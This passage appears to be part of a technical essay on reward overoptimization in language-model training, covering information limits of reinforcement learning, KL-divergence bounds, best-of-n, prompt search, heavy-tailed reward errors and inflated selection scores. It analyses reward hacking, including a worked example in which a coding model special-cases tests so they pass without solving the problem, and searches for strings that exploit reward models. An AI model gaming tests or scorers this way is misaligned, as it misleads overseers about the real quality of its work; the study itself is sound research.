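The last column covers supervised training, in which the model sees a correct answer instead of guessing. Its values rise as the pass rate falls, because a correct answer provides the most information when the model would hardly ever have found it. In reinforcement learning, a successful rollout at a pass rate of 0.01% also carries 13.3 bits, but 9,999 out of 10,000 rollouts fail, and each failure provides almost no information.

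A weak model normally succeeds only rarely. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, as the usual scaling trends in pre-training suggest, then most of the computing needed to get from one success in 100,000 to reliable success is spent while each rollout yields a small fraction of a bit. In practice, reinforcement learning depends on earlier training to raise the pass rate enough for grades to be informative.

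The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calculates how much information reinforcement learning and pre-training provide per token. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning chain of more than 10,000 tokens with a single grade at the end yields less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's task of a million tokens yields less than a millionth of a bit per token. In pre-training, each token provides up to 16 bits for an untrained model, about 11 once the model has learned token frequencies, and about 3 for most of the training. On long tasks the gap is around a million to one.

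The essay presents these figures as upper limits, and a model may learn less than the limit in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, though probably by only a few useful bits. Many of the bits in pre-training are worth very little, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The essay's best guess is that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it practises and does less for everything else.

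Reinforcement learning works despite being so inefficient mainly because a bit's value depends on what it is about. A grade is about exactly what the developers want to change. Next-token prediction provides far more information, but most of it is about spelling, phrasing and facts that don't affect whether the model completes a task. A strong pre-trained model often has the necessary skills already, and a small number of relevant bits can be enough to make it use them.

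### How little a model has to store

Thinking Machines tested whether a small add-on to the weights can store everything the model learns from the grades. One of its runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the grades supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard add-on for the eight-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, and training it alone worked as well as training all the weights.

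In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further. They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, using reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and adjusting 120 numbers raised it to 95%. The run had four attempts per problem and three passes through the data, or about 90,000 rollouts. The grades could have carried at most about 90,000 bits, so the 13-number update stored less than a four-hundredth of that.

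The size of the gain on GSM8K depends on the set-up. In a second group of runs, which used harder training problems, training 13 numbers raised the same model's score from 88.2% to 91.8%. The gain is clearer on harder tests. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1% after training 13 numbers, 53.2% after training 196, and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion.

Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse with so few trainable parameters, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues report that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that a worked solution doesn't show which of its features made it correct, so the model has to store all of them. In reinforcement learning, k attempts at a problem provide at most k useful bits, but the grades help separate useful features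 from the rest, because features that lead to success recur in the rewarded attempts while the others average out.

These 208 bits don't completely describe a new skill, because each number controls a fixed pattern of changes built from the model's existing weights. Morris and colleagues think the model already had the knowledge and training mainly changed its style, for instance by making answers longer. All the tests were in mathematics, and the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Llama 3 models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers.

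### Why a few bits can move every answer

The number of bits a scorer provides depends on how many alternatives it could have chosen among, whereas KL divergence depends on how unlikely the chosen behaviour was under the base policy. In best-of-16, neither can exceed four bits, because the scorer chooses among 16 answers sampled from that policy.

In training, the alternatives are whole policies, which can lie at any distance from the base policy. Suppose a developer keeps the higher-scoring of two finished models, a choice of one bit. If that model ends every answer with a compliment that the base policy would write once in a million answers, it is at least 13.8 nats from the base on every answer, even though the developer made the choice only once. The best of Mao and colleagues' sixteen coin-toss runs is a real example, and picking it out took at most four bits.

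The effect grows with the length of the answer. A single number in the weights might make a model slightly more formal at every token. If that adds 0.05 nats of divergence per token, a 600-token answer is 30 nats from the base policy, although the scorer may have supplied only one bit of information, indicating that the text should be more formal.

A shortage of bits limits how much detail a model can learn about its scorer. An update of 208 bits can't hold the answers to 7,500 problems, since even a yes or no for each would take 7,500 bits. But a model can exploit many of the scorer's mistakes without such detail. A pre-trained model can already produce longer answers, a more confident tone and more praise, and a few bits are enough to specify them.

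When the scorer is a reward model, the scarce information is somewhere else. Training can ask a reward model for as many scores as it likes, but everything the reward model knows about human preferences came from a limited set of comparisons, each worth at most one bit. Aouad and colleagues combine this limit with the KL budget in one formula. With M comparisons, the gain in true score is at most

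σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is now the spread of the true score. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Nobody can use the comparisons to do better than picking the best of those. If 600 of the compared answers are relevant, the ceiling is log 601 = 6.4 nats, or 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 8.7 nats, or 4.2σ.

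This suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data, because any divergence beyond that exploits the proxy without adding knowledge of what people want. The formula assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalize to other answers, but in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human raters, the formula's shape still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true score, both for best-of-n and for tilting.

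### What a short prompt can do

Prompt search shows the mismatch between bits and nats most clearly, because the whole result fits on a line. Take the instruction "answer in French". At the token prices above, its three or so tokens come to about 9 bits if they are easy to predict and 48 if they are not. The scorer may have supplied even less. A search that tries 1,000 instructions and keeps the best takes at most log₂ 1,000, or 10 bits, from the average scores. The model that wrote the candidates supplied the rest. (Some prompt optimizers, such as GEPA, also give the rewriting model written feedback on failures, which can carry much more than a score.)

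Suppose that users write in English and that, without an instruction, the model answers in French once in a million times. With the instruction "Answer in French", every answer is in French. The KL divergence from the original policy is then at least log(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats per answer. If the rate had been one in a billion, the same three words would have moved the policy by at least 20.7 nats. "Answer in full" is just as long but might barely change anything, so length alone gives no useful upper limit on how far an instruction can move the policy.

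There is no fixed limit on how far prompt search can move a deployed model's output. The base policy has one particular system prompt, or none, and an answer that is common under the new prompt can be almost impossible under the old one. A limit would exist if the base policy were an average over all possible instructions, each weighted by its probability. An instruction with a probability of 1 in 2³⁶ would then contribute that share of the average, so no answer could become more than 2³⁶ times as likely, and the KL divergence could not exceed 36 bits, or 25 nats. The same argument limits reranking of a mixed list.

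A developer with access to the model's probabilities can estimate the divergence K from a sample of answers written with the new prompt. The σ√(2K) bound then applies, because it holds for any policy, however it was produced. A prompt that moves answers by 2 nats can't raise the average of a normally distributed score by more than 2σ.

A prompt also has limits that retraining doesn't. It can only elicit behaviour that the model already produces under some instruction, and the search covers only the instructions that a person or program tries. Few of the resulting policies will be close to the tilted one. For example, an instruction to answer in French changes nearly every word, but if the scorer rewards only politeness, almost all of that KL divergence does nothing to raise the score.

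### Adding up several steps

A deployed system usually combines these steps, but the total change in nats is not generally the sum of the changes from each step. Suppose training shifts a bell curve of scores up by one σ, a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and a second step shifts it up by another σ, adding a further divergence of 0.5 nats from the trained policy. The final policy is 2σ above the base, which is a divergence of 2 nats, not 1. If the two steps went in opposite directions, each would still measure 0.5 nats, but the policy would end where it began.

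The general rule for going from a base policy to a middle policy and then to a final one is

KL(final ‖ base) = KL(final ‖ middle) + average of log(middle/base) over the final policy's answers

The last term looks like the KL divergence of the first step, but it averages over the final policy's answers instead of the middle policy's. Dymetman, in the paper on exponential families, writes the difference between the two as a separate term and shows that the divergences of the two steps add up to the total only when this term is zero. When the second step pushes further in the direction of the first, the term is positive and the total divergence exceeds the sum. With the reference resets that Huang and colleagues recommend, ten rounds limited to 0.5 nats each can therefore move a normal distribution of scores by 10σ. This puts the final policy 50 nats from where it started, although the ten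 limits add up to only 5 nats.

Each step multiplies the probability of a given behaviour by some factor, and the logarithms of these factors always add up to the logarithm of the total change. Suppose a coding model can use an exploit, such as special-casing the tests so that they pass without solving the problem. The base policy uses it in 1 of 10,000 answers. Prompt search finds an instruction, perhaps one that stresses passing the tests above all else, which raises the rate to 1 in 100. The system then draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scorer always ranks the exploit first, the chance that the selected answer uses it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

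| Step | Rate of the exploit afterwards | Times more likely | Log-ratio (nats) | KL divergence of the step, counting only exploit or no exploit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | 1% | 100 | 4.61 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-100 | 63% | 63 | 4.15 | 2.27 |
| Both together | 63% | 6,340 | 8.75 | 5.18 |

The log-ratios of the two steps add up to the total, apart from rounding, with 53% of the rise coming from the prompt and 47% from best-of-100. In percentage points, the prompt added one point and best-of-100 added 62. But without the new prompt, best-of-100 would have raised the exploit rate from 0.01% to just 1%. Each step makes the exploit about a hundred times more likely when it starts from a low rate, and the high final rate requires both.

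Each step's share depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If best-of-100 were counted first, it would get 4.60 nats and the prompt 4.15, because a behaviour that is already common has less room to grow. The total stays the same. Earlier steps can be added in the same way. If reinforcement learning had already raised the exploit's rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, that would add another 4.6 nats.

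The KL divergences in the last column are not additive, and they make the prompt look harmless. Its effect on the exploit is only 0.04 nats, because KL divergence averages over all answers and 99% of them still contain no exploit. A developer who checked each step against a KL limit of one nat could approve this prompt without noticing that it made the exploit a hundred times more common.

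## Theory: when selecting harder makes the result worse

In the coding example, selection spread an exploit because the scorer always ranked it first. Most scorers make less extreme errors, and the distribution of those errors determines whether harder selection helps or hurts. Errors unrelated to quality usually only make selection less effective. Harder selection can lower the true score when very large errors are too common, or when the size of the error depends on the quality of the answer.

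### Independent noise wastes part of the gain

Suppose the proxy score u is the true score v plus noise that has nothing to do with quality. The true score and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero. Among answers with proxy score u, a true score of v requires noise of exactly u − v, so the probability of v is proportional to

exp(−v²/2Var(truth)) · exp(−(u − v)²/2Var(noise))

This is also a bell curve in v, so its average is at its peak. Setting the slope to zero gives v/Var(truth) = (u − v)/Var(noise), and therefore

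average true score at u = u · Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise))

Gao and colleagues use this formula to describe regressional Goodhart, the loss that occurs when selection is partly based on noise. If the true score and the noise have equal variance, the true score rises half as much as the proxy score. For example, if each has a standard deviation of one point, best-of-1,000 raises the proxy score by about 4.6 points and the true score by 2.3, compared with 3.2 for a perfect scorer.

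The fraction is the same at every score, so it applies to any step that reweights answers by score alone. If best-of-n and the tilted policy reach the same average proxy score, they also reach the same average true score, even though they differ in KL divergence. Under this model the true score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues saw it rise and then fall, so their reward models must have had some other kind of error.

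### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score within any KL budget, however small.

To see why, suppose we raise the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t and leave all other proportions unchanged. Answers above the threshold each score at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the base probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises, while the average still gains about c or more.

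For example, if the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1, the average score is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87.

| Threshold | Base share above it | New share above it | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1% | 15,000 | 0.36 |

The first row is a gain of 17 standard deviations. With a bell curve, 0.15 nats could buy at most about half of one.

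In the first and last rows, 99% of answers are as good as before, and the other 1% have enormous scores because of large errors. If the errors are independent of quality, and large errors are far more common than equally high true scores, those answers are no better than average, so the true score stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A reply under the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the name by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill without becoming worse than random.

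Best-of-n can't produce these policies with only a few draws. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats and raises the average score in this example by only 0.3. The policy in the first row makes some answers ten million times as likely, so best-of-n would need at least ten million draws to match it.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average score of best-of-n grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ), where θ describes the tail of the score distribution. θ is 2 for a bell curve and less than 1 for the distributions the paper calls heavy-tailed. With θ = 0.25, the bound grows like (log n)⁴, which is fast but still finite for every n. For training, the paper proposes limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. Rényi divergence averages a power of the probability ratio, so a few answers whose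 probability rises sharply count for much more than they do under KL.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the low-divergence policies exist, but not that training will find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, they expect the proxy score and the divergence to grow together, and the true score may then improve. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the proxy score is very high, making the rare exploits more extreme raises it further without increasing the divergence, while quality contributes almost nothing to it. Filtering has a similar problem when the errors have a heavy enough tail. If a system redraws until an answer passes a threshold, the average true score returns to the base level as the threshold rises.

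Capping the scorer's output rules out the theorem's unlimited gains, but it can be a mistake when the true score itself is heavy-tailed. For example, capping a trading system's rewards removes the incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

### The tails of real reward models

A language model with a limited output length has a finite number of possible answers, so its scores have a maximum and cannot, strictly speaking, be heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether they behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that selection can reach.

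Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked close to a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. The team then searched directly for high-scoring strings. A policy that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 points, far less gain for that distance than the theorem describes. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so strings with higher scores could still exist.

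Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they raised each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty. They used a stronger reward model's score as the true score. As the policy moved away from the base model, the proxy score generally kept rising, while the true score rose and then collapsed. Raising the rewards to a power doesn't change the order of the answers, so best-of-n would have returned the same answers with or without it. It did more harm in training because training uses the size of each score.

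In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find token sequences that exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model, this time without altering the rewards. Under a KL penalty, the tail of the scores grew as the model learned to do this. A separate reward model's score again rose and then fell. The set-up was artificial, since the reward model's input left out the prompt and used the trained model's token numbers directly, but the experiment shows that measuring the tail before training may not be enough.

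The shape of the distribution also depends on the prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scored 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts in *Best-of-Tails* and found large differences between prompts, which they use to decide how cautiously to select. They call a tail heavy when many answers score close to a fixed maximum, so their estimates don't measure the risk that Kwa and colleagues describe.

### Errors that depend on quality

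Selecting harder can reduce accuracy even when the score has a fixed maximum. Hsu and colleagues used such scores on mathematics and multiple-choice tests, and accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of draws in best-of-n increased from 1 to 1,024.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true score without limit. Because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, they think the decline that Gao and colleagues observed came from a dependence between error and quality. They allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

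Their example of such a dependence has errors that average zero at every level of quality. True scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The scorer is exact for answers more than one point from the average, but for the ordinary answers in between, its error has a standard deviation of two. Among answers with a proxy score of 1.5, the average true score is 0.89. At a proxy score of 4, it is only 0.29. Nearly every answer that scores 4 is an ordinary one with a lucky error, because a truly excellent answer of that quality is far rarer. About 2% of answers score above 4, so best-of-100 is already enough to reach them. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit at extreme scores as 0. The average in fact climbs slowly back towards 1, but it never goes any higher.)

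Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their experiments to extremal Goodhart, in which selection favors answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The rule then fails for answers longer than any in the data.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that, in their setting, the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs. When errors can depend on quality, the tail alone doesn't reliably predict how much harm selection does. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case with heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the true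 score is low. In this case, harder selection drives the true score to zero, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail.

A pass-or-fail checker can also make systematic errors. Suppose that 40% of answers are right, and that the checker passes 90% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones. Of the answers that pass, 0.36/(0.36 + 0.282) = 56% are right, and drawing more answers until one passes can't improve on that. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a case in which running the checker repeatedly and taking a majority vote lowers this share to 50%. In this case, 60% of the wrong answers each pass three times in four, and the rest pass one time in twenty. Voting removes the occasional errors on the second group but makes the frequent errors on the first group certain, so with enough votes 60% of wrong answers pass instead of 47%. The share of right answers that pass stays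 at 90%, because the checker's verdicts on them never vary.

### The inflated score of the winner

Noise has a different effect when developers choose among prompts or checkpoints, because the score that picks the winner often becomes the score they report. Suppose m candidates are equally good, and each one's test score is its true pass rate plus noise with standard deviation σ. The largest of the m noise terms is M. For any positive t, exp(t · M) is at most the sum of the m separate exponentials, and for a bell curve each of these averages exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

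average of M ≤ (ln m)/t + tσ²/2

This expression also appeared in the derivation of the σ√(2K) limit on reward, with ln m in place of K. Choosing the best t gives

inflation ≤ σ · √(2 ln m)

On a test of 200 pass-or-fail items, the score of a candidate that passes half of them has a standard deviation of σ = √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. With 100 candidates, √(2 ln 100) is 3.03, so on average the winner's score exceeds its true pass rate by at most 10.7 points. About 9 points is typical if the candidates are independent. The 10.7-point limit still holds when all the candidates take the same test and their errors are correlated.

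| Candidates | 16 items | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 points | 7.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 38 points | 10.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 46 points | 13.1 points | 4.2 points |

Adding items lowers the limit much more than cutting candidates does. Going from 100 candidates to 10 lowers it by 29%, while using ten times as many items lowers it by 68%.

On average, a winner with an inflated score is still at least as good as a candidate picked at random, but a team can choose wrongly if it compares that score with one that selection hasn't inflated. Suppose the current prompt truly passes 55% of items and a fresh test measures it accurately. If the team searches over 100 new prompts that each truly pass 50%, the winner will typically appear to pass 59%, and the team will replace a better prompt with a worse one. Beam search chooses among noisy scores at every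 step, so inflation also limits how wide a beam is worth using.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how much selection inflates validation scores in the prompt optimizers GEPA and MIPROv2. In some runs with 16 validation items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first. In one comparison, the winners scored higher on validation items than on held-out items, by 13.8 points with 16 validation items and by 3.0 points with a larger set. Most of that difference arose because the small sets happened to be unusually easy or hard, not because of selection. Even the unmodified starting prompt's score was off by −8 to +17 points, so an estimate of the inflation due to selection has to subtract that error.

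### When the search adapts to the results

The √(2 ln m) formula assumes a fixed list of candidates. In practice, an engineer looks at the results, rewrites a prompt, drops an idea and tries again, so some candidates exist only because of earlier scores. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a bound that covers any way of choosing:

average inflation ≤ σ · √(2I)

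Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the noise in the scores, which measures how much the choice reveals about that noise. The proof requires noise with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, which an average of pass-or-fail grades always has. If an engineer chooses the prompt before seeing any scores, I is zero and so is the inflation. Picking the top score among m equally good candidates gives I = ln m, which reproduces the earlier formula.

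Testing many candidates is fairly harmless by this bound if one is far better than the others. That candidate wins whatever the noise, so the choice reveals little about the noise and the inflation is small. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates of which one was truly better, and both the inflation and the bound shrank as its advantage grew. Adding randomness to the choice also reduces the bound. Picking at random from the top 10 of 100 candidates lowers it from 10.7 points to 7.6 on the 200-item test, but also lowers the expected true score if the candidates really differ.

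For an adaptive search, m is the number of candidates the search could have produced, which may be far more than it tried. Suppose a program makes ten rewrites in a row and learns only whether each one beat the last. Ten yes-or-no results carry at most 10 bits, or 6.9 nats, so the limit is 3.7σ, the same as for 1,024 fixed candidates. If the program also reads which items failed and why, the information I can be much larger. An optimizer that copies the answers to test items into the prompt can inflate its score far more than the number of prompts it tried would suggest.

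### Comparing weights, selection and prompts

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, puts training, best-of-n and prompt search into one framework. Each method can reach a set of policies within a budget, such as an amount of training, a number of samples or a prompt length. Wahi measures exploitation by the gap, which is the average proxy score minus the average true score, with both on the same scale.

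KL divergence limits how much any of these methods can change the gap. If the scorer's error always lies within a range of width M, a policy K nats from the base can change the average error by at most

M · √(K/2)

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, under which the probability of any event can change by at most √(K/2). When both scores run from 0 to 1, the error can range from −1 to 1, so M is 2. The limit is then 0.2 at 0.02 nats and 1.0 at 0.5 nats. The second limit is almost uninformative, because the average error can't be larger than 1 anyway. Heavy-tailed errors have no finite M, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

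As with the σ√(2K) limit, applying this bound to prompt search requires measuring K from the model's outputs.

Wahi also shows that if one method can reach every policy that another can, the first method's worst possible gap is at least as large. But a particular training method may be unable to reproduce everything a prompt can do, and even when it can, the search may never find the worst policy. Training's greater flexibility therefore doesn't necessarily make it the most dangerous method.

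A larger divergence doesn't imply more exploitation either. Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, all with a true score of 0. The scorer wrongly gives the second output a 1, so the base policy has a gap of 0.33.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three outputs | KL divergence (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Farther | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
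| Nearer | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The policy at 0.013 nats is more exploited than the one at 0.280, because it moved towards the scorer's mistake while the other moved away. No optimizer would choose the farther policy, though, since its proxy score is lower than the base policy's. Wahi's second illustration is a fairer test because every policy in it results from optimizing the score. It has five outputs and two faulty scorers:

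| Output | Base probability | True score | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates the two rarest outputs, while scorer B overrates the most common one. The tilted policy with β = 0.05 stands in for training. For prompt search, Wahi uses a family of policies that can only shift probability towards one end of the list or the other, up to a fixed strength. Real prompts don't work this way, but the family captures the idea of a blunt tool with a limited reach. These are the results:

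| Step | KL with A (nats) | True score with A | KL with B (nats) | True score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Prompt stand-in, full strength | 1.22 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Training stand-in | 2.66 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-8 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.35 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

With scorer A, moderate selection raises the true score a lot. Best-of-8 gives the highest true score that best-of-n can reach, but best-of-100 scores slightly worse than no selection. The prompt stand-in does well because it shifts probability too coarsely to concentrate on output e. With scorer B, this coarseness doesn't help, and the prompt stand-in lowers the true score more than the training stand-in does, even at a slightly smaller divergence.

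Every policy in the table is closer to the base with scorer B than with scorer A, but its true score is much lower. Output a has probability 1/2 under the base, so a policy that always writes it is only ln 2 = 0.69 nats away. KL divergence therefore can't rank steps by the harm they do, although it can put an upper limit on the error a step adds when the errors are bounded or light-tailed. A ranking would also require knowing which outputs the scorer overrates and how common they were before the step.

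## Experiments with a known true score: best-of-n against reinforcement learning

To find the point where harder selection starts to lower the true score, an experimenter needs that score for every output, including the thousands that best-of-n discards. Human ratings are too slow and expensive for this, so most experiments use a large model to score the outputs and treat its scores as the truth.

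### A model in place of people

Gao and colleagues built the set-up that later work copies. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project on training models to follow instructions. It scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as preferred. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, and used each as a proxy for the large one. The policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, that had already learned to imitate answers written by people.

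The team trained or sampled from these policies against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n respectively, and recorded the proxy and true scores during optimization. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the true score to a standard deviation of one.

The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. On a single question, the true score can fall and then rise as n increases. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a true score of 0.48. Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 both returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a true score of 0.55.

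### The two curves

As the KL divergence grew, the average true score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √KL and found that the two methods needed different formulas:

best-of-n: true score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d · (α − β · log d)

The team fitted the coefficients α and β to the data from each method. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on a KL penalty.)

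The true score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a true score of α²/(4β). The score falls back to the base policy's level at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β · log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a true score of β · d. The score returns to the base level at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the peak's distance and about 7.4 times its KL divergence, so the decline is more gradual than with best-of-n.

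To see the shapes, take made-up coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15 for best-of-n, and α = 0.35 and β = 0.14 for reinforcement learning:

| KL divergence (nats) | True score, best-of-n | True score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.60 (peak) | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 | too many draws | 0.63 (peak) |
| 50 | too many draws | 0.54 |

The linear part of each formula, α · d, is proportional to d, as is σ√(2K), the limit on how much K nats can raise the score. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, that limit is 1.41 · d, so α could not exceed 1.41 even with a perfect scorer. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to noise in the proxy, and most of the β term to extremal Goodhart.

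The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only afterwards ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new data followed the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from small divergences to large ones, but the team had not fixed its form in advance. This second formula can't be right very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite. Alternatives with a finite slope either predicted the later data worse or needed an extra coefficient.

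Larger proxies gave better curves, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on β, so a small drop in β can move the peak much further out. In the made-up example, lowering β from 0.14 to 0.12 moves the peak from 20 nats to 46.

Making the policy larger had less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy score and true score was nearly the same for both. This suggests that a more capable policy doesn't exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two sizes.

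### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it afterwards. Best-of-n always samples from the base policy, so its divergence grows only like log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of the divergence, grew by about the same amount at each step.

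Plotting true score against proxy score removes most of this difference. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same true score, but its true score later peaked higher.

One method can produce ten times the KL divergence of another for the same selection. Suppose answers vary in two independent, normally distributed traits, and the scorer rewards only the first. Shifting the traits' averages by a and b standard deviations produces a KL divergence of (a² + b²)/2 nats. A policy that shifts only the rewarded trait, by one standard deviation, is 0.5 nats from the base. If training also shifts the ignored trait by three standard deviations, the policy is 5 nats from the base, but its score is no higher.

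This waste is one reason Gao and colleagues reject KL divergence for comparing methods. Within a single method, KL divergence gave smooth curves and consistent peaks in their experiments. This may be because a given training algorithm wastes a similar share of its divergence each time. Proxy score is a better axis for comparing methods, but it is harder to forecast, and they found no satisfactory formula for how it grows with d.

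Newer experiments with trained policies have concentrated on training alone, so the direct comparison with best-of-n still rests mainly on these GPT-3 models.

### Whether a KL penalty helps

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. The true score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but stopping an unpenalized run at that divergence would have given the same true score. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the true score, which widened the gap between them.

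The team warned that the result might depend on their training settings. PPO itself also limits how far each update can move from a recent policy. This limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, but the team could not explain why.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a replication with newer models. The team used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the source of true scores, fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict its ratings, and then trained policies against these judges with the GRPO algorithm. When the judges gave a rating without reasoning first, every policy ended with a high proxy score and a poor true score. With larger judges, the true score peaked higher and fell later. With the largest of these judges, the true score collapsed at all four penalty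 weights tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a policy's true score can depend on the path it takes during training as well as its distance from the base policy. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true scores, and plotted those scores against measured KL divergence. Some runs kept a fixed penalty towards the base policy, while others periodically reset the penalty's reference to the current policy. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the resets worked better than any fixed penalty weight. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets, against 62% with a well-tuned fixed penalty. Resets also helped in two of the three other models tested and made almost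 no difference in the third.

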